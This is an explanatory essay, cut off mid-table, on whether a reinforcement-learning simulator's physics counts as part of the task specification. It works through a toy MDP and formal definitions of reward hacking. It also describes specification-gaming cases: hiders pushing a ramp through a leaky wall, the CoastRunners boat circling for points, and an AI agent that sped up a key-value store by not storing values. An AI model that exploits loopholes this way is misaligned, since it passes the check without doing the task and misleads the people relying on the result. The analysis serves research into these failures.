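# Whether a simulator's dynamics count as part of the task specification

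## Reward, dynamics and the meanings of "task"

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Robotics researchers do much of this training in simulators, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking anything and thousands of copies can run at once. But people write the simulator's code, and it sometimes models the physics of solid objects incorrectly.

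Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot to reach a goal on the far side of a wall, and rewards it for being there. The designer expects the robot to walk around the wall, but the physics code fails to make the wall solid at one spot, and after enough attempts the robot learns to go straight through. If the robot reaches the goal and collects the reward, what did the designer get wrong?

The reward function seems correct, because the designer did want the robot at the goal, and the fault seems to lie in the physics. It is much less clear whether a mistake in the physics is a mistake in *specifying the task* or only a bug in the simulator where the robot trained. Researchers give different answers, partly because they disagree and partly because they use "task" to mean different things.

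Leaky walls occur in practice. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying far outside the play area. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this episode in *AI Finds A Way*.

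Newer simulators have not fixed the problem. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, ran more than ten robot-control models on five current benchmarks, which use the physics engines MuJoCo or PhysX. Neither engine guarantees that two bodies won't overlap at the end of a step. In one episode, a robot had correctly placed a can in a basket when PhysX wrongly computed that the can was embedded in the basket's wall. The engine removed the supposed overlap in a single step, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to a fixed numerical threshold in the collision code, which was too coarse for the small pieces that make up a thin wall. In these benchmarks the error usually turned a success into a failure, but it could have helped a robot rewarded for getting cans out of baskets.

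### The parts of the model

The standard model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A toy version of the wall puzzle is enough to show all its parts. It is a constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and no one has run it as an experiment. In the six-part form that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, an MDP consists of:

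- A set of states, the situations the agent can be in. The toy has three: Start, Goal and End. End is where finished episodes go, and the agent stays there and earns nothing.
- A set of actions. In Start the robot can "walk" or "clip", that is, go for the bad spot in the wall. In Goal and End its choice makes no difference.
- The transition dynamics, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action. Walking leads to Goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise to End (the robot trips, say).
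- A distribution over starting states. The robot always begins in Start.
- A reward function. It pays 1 for the single step the robot spends in Goal, after which the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else.
- A discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Here it is 0.9, so a reward of 1 that arrives one step after the start counts as 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

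In the simulator, clipping always leads to Goal. Under the *intended dynamics*, the rule the designer had in mind or wanted to imitate, the robot hits the wall and the episode ends without reward. The two sets of dynamics are otherwise the same.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state: "always walk" is one policy, and "walk nine times in ten, otherwise clip" is another. The return of one run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the value of a policy, written J(π), is its expected return. For the two pure policies the values take one line each:

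- Walk, under either set of dynamics: 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72.
- Clip, in the simulator: 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.90.
- Clip, under the intended dynamics: 0 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.

Ranking policies by value gives a policy ordering. Clip ranks above walk in the simulator but below it under the intended dynamics. A policy that clips with probability p and walks otherwise has value 0.72 + 0.18p in the simulator and 0.72 − 0.72p under the intended dynamics. Raising p therefore increases the first value and decreases the second, so one ordering is the exact reverse of the other. An agent training in the simulator gets feedback only from the simulator's ordering.

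One more quantity shows where the disagreement sits. The visit count of a state and action, under a given policy, is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted:

F(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the agent is in state s taking action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then the reward for each state and action, multiplied by its visit count and added up:

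J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

In the toy example, with the counts for each state summed over actions, this comes to:

| Policy | Dynamics | Visits to Start | Visits to Goal | Visits to End | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Simulator | 1 | 0.72 | 8.28 | 0.72 |
| Walk | Intended | 1 | 0.72 | 8.28 | 0.72 |
| Clip | Simulator | 1 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 0.90 |
| Clip | Intended | 1 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 |

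The visits in each row add up to 10, the total weight of all discounted steps (1/(1 − 0.9)). The reward function is the same in all four rows, so the entire gap between 0.90 and 0 comes from the visit counts, which depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward.

The separation between rewards and physics is partly a matter of notation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) write a single function for the joint probability of the next state and the reward, and call it the dynamics of the MDP. They then derive the transition probabilities and expected rewards from that function.

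The dynamics can enter the reward function less visibly when the reward depends on where the agent lands. Skalse and colleagues point out that, once the dynamics are fixed, one can always turn such a reward into a function of the current state and action alone by averaging over the possible next states. Suppose the designer of the toy example had given a reward of 1 for *arriving* at Goal rather than for being there. After averaging, the reward for clipping in Start would be 1 under the simulator's dynamics and 0 under the intended ones. The same rule would then yield two different reward functions, and a bug in the physics would look like a bug in the reward. The averaging is harmless while the dynamics are fixed but misleading when they are themselves in question, which is why the toy example rewards being in Goal.

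### Three readings of the simulator

The simulator can be regarded as part of what the designer specified. The designer wrote the physics code, which determines how the agent can reach the goal, as well as the reward function, which determines how much reward the agent gets for reaching it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On this view, the designer of the leaky wall misspecified the task, even though the reward function was fine.

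A narrower view treats the simulator, including its leaky walls, as fixed, so the designer specifies only the reward. Skalse and colleagues take this approach in their formal definition of reward hacking, which compares two reward functions in a single MDP with its reward removed. In the toy example, if the training reward and the designer's true reward both give 1 for being in Goal, they are the same function and rank every pair of policies the same way, so the comparison finds no fault. To find one, we have to suppose that the designer's true reward was different and, for instance, subtracted something for passing through walls.

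Roboticists mostly think of a simulator in a third way, as an estimate of some target world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulated dynamics as an approximation to real dynamics and say that no simulator is perfect. They warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling inaccuracies, and they name the modelling of physical contact as a key source of error. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, formalize the standard version of the problem. As in the toy example, the simulator and the target share their states, actions, reward function and discount factor, and differ only in their transition dynamics. The aim is to train a policy in the simulator that has high value in the target.

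Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that can be measured under the third reading. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's value in simulation and in reality, and the reality gap is the mismatch between the two worlds. In the toy example, the performance gap is 0 for walking and 0.90 for clipping. The dynamics part of the reality gap is the average distance between the two transition rules, taken over states and actions drawn from the real world. This average can miss the hole in the wall if the real-world data come from a robot that always walks. Those data never include the clip action at Start, so the measured dynamics gap is zero.

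Errors of this sort can arise in a simulator that has no bugs but leaves out something that matters. Deng and colleagues trained a policy in a maze where the agent was a point that appeared to move without friction, then transferred it to a simulated four-legged robot in the same maze. The policy had learned to take corners fast and tight, and the robot immediately hit the walls.

On both the broad reading and the estimate reading, something is wrong with the leaky wall. The two readings differ when there is no target world to estimate. The hide-and-seek designers were not imitating an actual playground, so their simulator could not be a poor copy of one. It could still differ from what they had in mind, which is why the definition of intended dynamics covers both cases. What a designer had in mind is harder to determine than the behavior of a robot, which can be measured, because hardly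 anyone building a maze consciously specifies that its walls are solid.

### Who means what by "task"

The literature has at least half a dozen meanings for "task", and they differ on whether the dynamics are part of it.

Some papers equate the task with the reward function. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a particular choice of reward function for a given MDP. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) adds elements such as a discount that can vary from one transition to another, but still specifies the task "on top of" the transition dynamics. An agent heading for the kitchen and another heading for the conference room can then have different tasks in the same office building. *Task Phasing* (2022) likewise splits the MDP into an environment (states, actions, transitions and discount factor) and a task (the reward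 function and a schedule of when the learning agent has control).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines an environment as an MDP without a reward function, and a task as an MDP without transition dynamics. Under these definitions, the robot has the same task in the leaky simulator and the solid-walled world, which are two different environments. Deng and colleagues formalise a reinforcement learning task as the entire MDP, including transitions, so the robot has a different task in each world. The claim that "the task was misspecified" is therefore false under the first definition of a task and almost automatically true under the second.

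Even Sutton and Barto's textbook is slightly inconsistent about what defines a task. They say that the computation of reward "defines the task facing the agent", and they advise designers to use reward to convey what they want achieved, not how. A few lines after the first remark, they say that one identifies a specific decision-making task by selecting particular states, actions and rewards together.

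Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate two questions that the other usages combine, namely what task the designer has in mind and what signal conveys it to the agent. Reward, they suggest, belongs to the second question. For the first, they survey the usual candidates (a goal, a reward function, a reward function with a discount factor, an optimal policy) and find them inadequate, since naming the best behaviour leaves out how bad the other behaviours are. They propose richer objects instead, including a set of acceptable policies and a partial ordering of policies. A reward function *realises* a task in an environment when the values it produces there are consistent with the designer's ordering.

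To apply the definition to the toy example, let the task be the ordering "walking is better than clipping". Under the intended dynamics, the reward of 1 in Goal realises that task, because walking has a value of 0.72 and clipping has a value of 0. In the simulator, the same reward fails to realise it, because clipping has a value of 0.90 and walking still has 0.72. Whether a reward function expresses what the designer wants therefore depends on the dynamics it runs in. This does not settle whose mistake the leaky wall was. A defender of the broad view can take it as proof that the dynamics belong in the specification, while a defender of the narrow view can reply that a designer who is given an environment should write a reward to suit it.

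From here on, "task" has its ordinary meaning of what the designer wants done, and does not refer to any part of the mathematics. "Environment" means the MDP without its reward function. "Specification" means what the designer supplies to convey the task. The *broad specification* is the reward function, the environment and the training set-up together. The *narrow specification* is the reward function alone, within a given environment.

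## Arguments for and against counting the whole environment as the specification

### Where the broad view comes from

Krakovna and colleagues give the best-known statement of the broad view, counting both the training environment and auxiliary rewards as part of the specification. Their example of a simulator bug is a blocky humanoid from Code Bullet's 2019 *AI Learns to Walk*. It was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

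Krakovna and colleagues attribute the sliding walker to a "failure of abstraction", which they think can also happen outside simulators. The designer relied on a simplified picture of the physics, and the agent exploited a place where the picture was wrong. The researchers conclude that incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics led the designer to misspecify the robot's task. They compare this to a system that optimises real traffic, whose designer wrongly assumes that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Designers seldom state such assumptions, and probably never think of most of them.

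The weaker claim in this reasoning is that a specification rests on assumptions about the environment and can fail when they are false. The stronger claim is that the environment is itself part of the specification. The traffic example supports only the weaker claim, because the designer did not build the routing infrastructure and could only be mistaken about it. The weaker claim is hard to deny, so the dispute is about the stronger one.

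*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best short statement of the broad view. It describes an agent that discovers a buffer overflow (a programming error that lets data be written outside the memory set aside for it) in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. Amodei and colleagues write that, to the agent, this is not a bug but "simply how the environment works", and is as valid a strategy as any other.

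Their example is a bug in the reward code, not in the physics, although they also mention agents that win video games by exploiting glitches. They may not hold the broad view. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong, and separate a wrong formal objective from a correct objective with poor training data. A robot that trained with a simulated wall it could pass through, and then walked into a solid one, could belong in either group.

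Later authors use the words loosely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified when its rewards don't match the designer's preferences, and a few lines later gives bugs in training environments as examples of "subtle misspecifications". *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites Krakovna and colleagues for the term "specification gaming" but restricts it to exploiting a literal *reward* specification.

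### The best policy depends on the reward and the dynamics together

The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

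Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 20 targets worth one point each and that a boat has time to circle the lagoon ten times, passing three targets on each circle. Completing the course earns 20 points. Circling earns 30 if the lagoon's targets reappear and 3 if they don't, so the best policy changes even though the reward is one point per target in both versions. Without reappearing targets, the score would be harmless but still slightly wrong, because a boat that had hit every target would gain nothing by crossing the finish line.

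Dharna and colleagues argue that one must consider the whole environment, not just the reward function, and that rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task. The first claim is correct and follows from the formula for a policy's value, in which the dynamics determine the visit counts that multiply the rewards. The second claim does not follow from that formula. Similarly, a taxi passenger specifies only the destination, even though the best route also depends on the streets.

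Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system must do, has a notation that keeps the two apart. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take it from Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the domain, S for the specification of the machine and R for what the stakeholders require. The formula means that if D holds, a machine that meets S will satisfy R. In the toy example, D could be "walls are solid", S "maximise the discounted reward for being in Goal", and R "the robot walks around the wall". With solid walls, S leads to R because walking is worth 0.72 and clipping 0. In the leaky simulator, D is false, and R fails although S has not changed. The outcome depends on both D and S, but Zave and Jackson call only S the specification.

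The designer can also reduce how much a reward depends on the dynamics. Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, that is, a reward for intermediate steps that makes learning easier. *Cleaning Gridworld*, as the 2026 paper may be called for short, restates a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues about shaping rewards of the form

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, γ the discount factor and φ any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the boat's progress along the course. Adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that when the discounted terms are added up, each φ cancels against the next:

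−φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) − γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) − …

In an endless run with bounded φ, the shaping terms cancel except for −φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Circling therefore earns nothing extra under any dynamics, however fast the targets reappear. The cancellation would not have helped with the leaky wall, where the robot collects the reward for the goal itself.

### The designer chose the simulator

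Another argument for the broad view is that designers are responsible for their simulators because they wrote or chose them. This is clearly true to some extent. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the decisions that go into a simulator: what to model or leave out, which parameters to use, and how to represent continuous motion in discrete steps. Shorter steps generally make the physics more accurate but take longer to compute, so a designer who picks long steps to save time has knowingly accepted some error.

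*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts the duration of the time step as part of the "problem specification", along with the reward function, the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode. Only 1 of the 10 papers it examined described all of these thoroughly. The time step affects the transition dynamics, so this specification extends beyond the reward.

But a designer who chooses a long time step has not chosen a hole in the wall. Nobody decides on a bug, so it is a stretch to say that the designer "specified" it. Turner's *Computational Intention* (2020) gives this objection a philosophical basis. The mathematical definition of the greatest common divisor becomes a specification only when somebody takes it to govern a program, so that the program is wrong if the two disagree. Somebody who found the same program on a scrap of paper might guess that it computes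 greatest common divisors. The definition would then be a theory of the program, and a disagreement would mean that the theory was wrong. Turner's test is whether people revise the program or the definition when the two disagree.

When a simulated robot goes through a wall, its designers usually want to fix the wall; they don't conclude that the flaw was intended. By Turner's test, then, the faulty physics did not define what the robot should do.

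However, designers revise faulty reward functions too. Nobody decides to put a minus sign in the wrong place, but everyone would call the resulting reward misspecified, so the lack of a decision can't be what excludes the simulator from the specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports that Turner regards the definition of a specification as an idealisation, since people revise specifications that turn out not to express what the client wanted.

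A better reason to treat the reward differently is that a policy can do badly by the reward function but can't violate the transition dynamics, because whatever the robot does in the simulator conforms to them. Dynamics are therefore not usually a standard of success. They are closer to one when they encode the rules of a game, because anyone who asks for a chess-playing program has, in effect, specified how the pieces move. A maze wall is more like a rule of chess than like the friction of a floor, so a leak in the wall is something like a misprint in the rule book. The broad view is most natural in such cases.

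### What the agent can know

The slogan of Amodei and colleagues suggests a further argument, that the agent has no access to unstated intentions. The robot in the toy example learns only from the simulator's reward and dynamics, so it cannot find out that the wall was supposed to be solid. On this argument, the reward and dynamics must be the specification.

This argument is right about blame. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. But the robot's ignorance doesn't show where the designer went wrong, because the robot would be just as ignorant if the reward were correct and the simulator faulty. The argument is also too broad, because it applies just as well to an agent that overwrites its own reward (reward tampering), and hardly anyone would say that the designer specified that.

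The premise is also less true of agents built on language models, which have learned a great deal about what people want. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose job was to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent raised the throughput sixfold by not saving the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the agent's program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had written down that the program must save the values it was given. Krentsel and colleagues think a human expert would probably have rejected this solution out of common sense. They say that AI agents have broad knowledge but can't be assumed to apply it reliably where the instructions leave something out.

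What Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness includes knowing which behaviour human supervisors are looking for. They found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already answered 85 percent of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

The designer's specification doesn't depend on what the agent can know, though that does affect what one can expect of the agent. If the specification did depend on this, the same leaky simulator would be part of it for a robot trained from scratch but not for one that understood what walls are for. That would be odd, because the designer would have done the same thing in both cases.

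### When a loophole counts as success

People disagree partly because they judge the same behaviour for different purposes. According to Krakovna and colleagues, researchers who develop learning algorithms want an agent that achieves the objective it is given, so they see exploiting a loophole as a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find novel solutions. In their account, people who want a job done see the same behaviour as a failure.

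In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over. This solves the problem as written but is useless to anyone who wants a stack of blocks.

From the first perspective, the simulator as coded is the problem, including its leaks, and there are no intended dynamics to compare it with. The broad view then follows almost automatically, but there is also no basis for saying that anything has gone wrong. The word "misspecified" makes sense only from the second perspective, which has an intended outcome to measure against.

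Neither perspective fully matches real benchmarks. OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark meant to measure how well learning systems play racing games. The agent's high score showed that the algorithm was good at getting points, but it was poor evidence that the agent could race. The people testing the algorithm also had an intention, which the game as coded did not satisfy.

Surprise also does not show that something is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, but admit they have no objective way to distinguish the desirable ones from the undesirable ones.

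### One word for several faults

A practical objection to the broad view is that it puts too many things under one name. If the reward and the simulator are both "specification", then a reader told that "the designer misspecified the task" can no longer tell which of them to fix.

The difference between dynamics and objective matters to engineers because errors in each need different fixes. *Physical AI* (2026) separates a dynamics gap, where the simulated physics is wrong, from an objective gap, where success in simulation isn't real success. To diagnose a dynamics gap, engineers send identical commands to the simulated and real robots and compare the responses. They can then measure the robot's physical parameters more accurately or train under randomly varied dynamics. An objective gap exists if, for example, the simulator counts a part as inserted because it has reached the right depth,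 although it would not hold in a real fixture. Better friction estimates would not fix that error. Engineers instead compare the simulator's success labels with physical outcomes, then redefine success and relabel the data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults with separate checks. To check for reward hacking, one looks for a loophole in the reward. If the policy has discovered impossible behaviour, which suggests a simulator bug, one tries to reproduce that behaviour with a scripted policy.

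Defenders of the broad view can reply that a general term doesn't rule out more specific ones. Krentsel and colleagues, for example, use "reward hacking" for exploits of two gaps but still distinguish between them. The requirement gap is between what the stakeholders want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is between the assumed environment and the real one. The key-value store had both. Less predictable test values would have narrowed the model gap without supplying the missing requirement to store values, and adding that requirement would not have made the test values more representative.

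Krakovna and colleagues also list capturing the task in a reward function as a separate challenge from avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain. Dharna and colleagues say that reward and environment jointly specify a task, but they still group their cases roughly by the repair each needs. The objection therefore counts against using "misspecified" as a complete diagnosis, but not against the broad view.

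### A simulator as an estimate

A more serious objection is that many simulators are models of something. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* explains Turner's distinction between models and specifications. A model describes a system, and people refine the model when the two don't match, whereas a specification prescribes what a system should do, and people refine the system when it falls short. When a simulated robot and the real one behave differently, engineers correct the simulator rather than the robot, so they are treating the simulator as a model.

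Seen this way, an error in the physics is an error of estimation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that friction, mass and inertia can be hard to measure precisely and can change over time, and that a policy trained with the wrong values may overshoot or undershoot. It would be strange to say that an engineer who measured the floor's friction slightly wrong had misspecified the task. She knew what she wanted the robot to do and was wrong about the floor. (Statisticians do call a model "misspecified" when it can't represent the process that produced the data, which may add to the confusion, but they mean that the model is wrong about the world and not about anyone's wishes.)

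Fixing the two kinds of error also takes different resources. Krentsel and colleagues argue that human judgement is the bottleneck for the requirement gap, and faithful, often costly evaluation is the bottleneck for the model gap. More measurements of the floor will improve the friction estimate, but they won't show whether the designer minds if the robot scratches the floor.

This objection is convincing for simulators that copy something real, but not for invented worlds like the hide-and-seek arena, where the code may be the only written record of the intended rules. If a wall there lets objects through by mistake, the designers have written down their intention incorrectly, which is much closer to misspecifying a reward than to making a bad measurement. The broad view is therefore more plausible for invented worlds than for copied ones, though many simulators combine the two by placing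 models of real robots in made-up rooms.

### Reading the reward in light of its environment

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take a position between the broad and narrow views, in which the environment is not part of the specification but is needed to interpret it. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it, and interpret that evidence in the context of the environment for which the designer wrote the reward.

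Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward leaves out lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice considered, so the omission is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

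The method turns this into an inference rule. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they have in mind. Let w̃ be the written reward, w a candidate for the true one and M̃ the designer's environment. Each reward is a list of weights on features of the robot's path, such as time spent on grass. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

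where φ̃ is the average feature total of the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be by the standard of w. The number β expresses how competent the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. This sum makes the method computationally demanding because each term requires solving a planning problem.

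Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot inferred a range of possible rewards and chose paths that did well under the worst of them. It avoided the lava far more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally, including in some tests where it had no feature that identified lava. It did less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as one of the familiar terrains and the written reward depended on those labels. Because the labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw observations, the robot had more trouble inferring a reward that matched the behaviour and estimating how uncertain that reward was. A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

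The leaky wall shows what the rule depends on. Suppose there are two candidates for the designer's true reward, equally likely at first. The plain reward gives 1 for being in Goal. The strict reward does the same but subtracts 1 if the robot passes through a wall. The designer, who could have written either, wrote the plain one. Let β be 5, and suppose for simplicity that the robot always follows the best policy for the reward it is given. The result depends on which dynamics go into M̃:

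| Dynamics used in M̃ | Chance of writing the plain reward if it is the true one | Chance of writing it if the strict reward is the true one | Resulting probability of the plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (solid wall) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Simulator (leaky wall) | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With a solid wall, both rewards make the robot walk, so the robot can't learn from the designer's choice between them whether it may pass through walls. In the leaky simulator, clipping through the wall is worth 0.90 if the plain reward is the true one and −0.10 if the strict one is, for an average of 0.40. Walking is worth 0.72 under either reward, so the robot walks.

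With the leaky simulator in M̃, the inference goes wrong. The rule assumes that the designer foresaw the clipping, and a designer who foresaw it and objected would almost certainly have written the strict reward. The robot therefore becomes 98 percent sure that the designer doesn't mind, which raises the expected value of clipping to 0.88, so the robot goes through the wall.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M̃ as the world in which the designer *believes* the robot will act, which would be the one with the solid wall. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes M̃ as the fixed training environment that the agent faces, which would be the leaky simulator. The two descriptions refer to the same environment in Lavaland, so the difference doesn't matter there. When the bug is in the training simulator, the method works only if somebody supplies the intended dynamics separately.

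Designers can also look for gaps in their assumptions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which the written reward leads to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one of the useful environments, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which would have been rated as easy.

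## Definitions of reward hacking that hold the dynamics fixed

Inverse reward design gives different answers for a solid wall and a leaky one, so anyone using it has to decide which environment the designer meant. The best-known formal definitions of reward hacking don't require that decision, because they fix a single environment before comparing anything.

### Two rewards in one environment

Skalse and colleagues start from an MDP without its reward function, which they write as

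(S, A, T, I, _, γ)

The letters stand for the states, the actions, the transition dynamics, the distribution over starting states and the discount factor. The blank is where the reward function would go. They also fix a set Π of policies that the agent might end up with. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to Π and this environment, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

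J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under R₁ and R₂. In words, there is some pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a reversal.

Usually R₁ is the proxy reward that the agent trains on and R₂ is the true reward. The dynamics T appear only in the list of givens. J₁ and J₂ both use the same T, so any disagreement between them must come from the rewards.

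Skalse and colleagues check whether any change of policy that increases the proxy reward could decrease the true reward. They consider every pair of policies, even though training aims for the best one, because training often settles on a suboptimal policy and can then improve suddenly, so nobody can say in advance which policies it will pass through.

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward function gives a number of points for each room, and a policy's value is the sum over the rooms it cleans. The designer's proxy either leaves out some of the rooms or ignores differences between them:

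| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable | Ignoring the kitchen can turn a ranking into a tie but can't reverse it |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen: 1 to 0 by the proxy, 1 to 2 in truth |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone: 2 to 1 by the proxy, 2.5 to 3 in truth |

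A proxy can safely leave things out, roughly, if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. This is easy to get wrong, since raising the kitchen's true value from 2 to 3 is enough to make a harmless proxy hackable.

The example has almost no dynamics. The robot makes one choice among eight sets of rooms, and the rooms it chooses become clean. The example illustrates a faulty reward well, but it has no physics that could be faulty.

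### Why unhackable proxies are rare

The main results depend on the formula for a policy's value, J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a). Once the dynamics T are fixed, each policy has a fixed list of visit counts F, which is a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each weighted by its reward. Value is therefore *linear* in reward: doubling every reward doubles the policy's value, and adding two reward functions adds the values they give it.

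Because of this linearity, policies with equal value under R₁ lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal value under R₂. If the two surfaces through some policy are tilted differently, and there is room to move in every direction from that policy, then some small step raises the value under R₁ and lowers it under R₂. The two rewards therefore rank the policies before and after the step in opposite order. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide. If the rewards also increase in the same direction, they rank all policies identically.

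The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any policy set Π that contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must be *equivalent* (they give the same policy ordering) unless one of them is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value). The theorem still applies when Π is restricted to all policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain an open set.

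In the cleaning robot example, allowing random choices makes an unhackable pair of rewards hackable. The true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0) are unhackable as long as the robot chooses a definite set of rooms. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 from both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, gets an average of 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. The second robot does worse on the proxy but better on the true reward, so the pair is hackable once random choices are allowed.

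Skalse and colleagues' second theorem gives a more favorable result for finite sets of policies. Every reward function R₁ has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. One can find the partner by gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every ranking. A ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses, so at the first tie the changed reward has lost one or more distinctions between policies but has not reversed any.

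The proof needs a path on which the policies don't all become tied at once, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that such a path doesn't always exist. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every difference in value is a multiple of the same number, so when one difference reaches zero they all do. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. The toy example shows the gap when Π contains only "always walk" and "always clip". Two points always lie on a line, and a non-trivial reward must rank one of the two policies higher, so any two such rewards either agree completely or are hackable. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the visit counts are not collinear. The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, which seems fair, since three policies will usually satisfy the condition.

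Skalse and colleagues note that their first theorem makes no assumptions about the transition function, so it holds in both the leaky simulator and the solid-walled world. But each application of the theorem concerns only one world, and the theorem gives no way to compare the two worlds.

### Charging the robot for clipping

When the training reward and the true reward are the same function, as in the original toy example, the pair is unhackable in every environment, however inaccurate the simulator is. This is correct about the reward, but it doesn't help the designer diagnose why the robot goes through walls.

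To get one, let the true reward subtract a charge c whenever the robot takes the clip action in Start, and leave the training reward alone. The robot pays the charge at the first step, so there is no discount on it. In the simulator, clipping is now truly worth 0.90 − c, while walking is still worth 0.72:

| Charge c | True value of clipping in the simulator | Pair in the simulator | True value of clipping with a solid wall | Pair with a solid wall |
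|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Unhackable | 0 | Unhackable |
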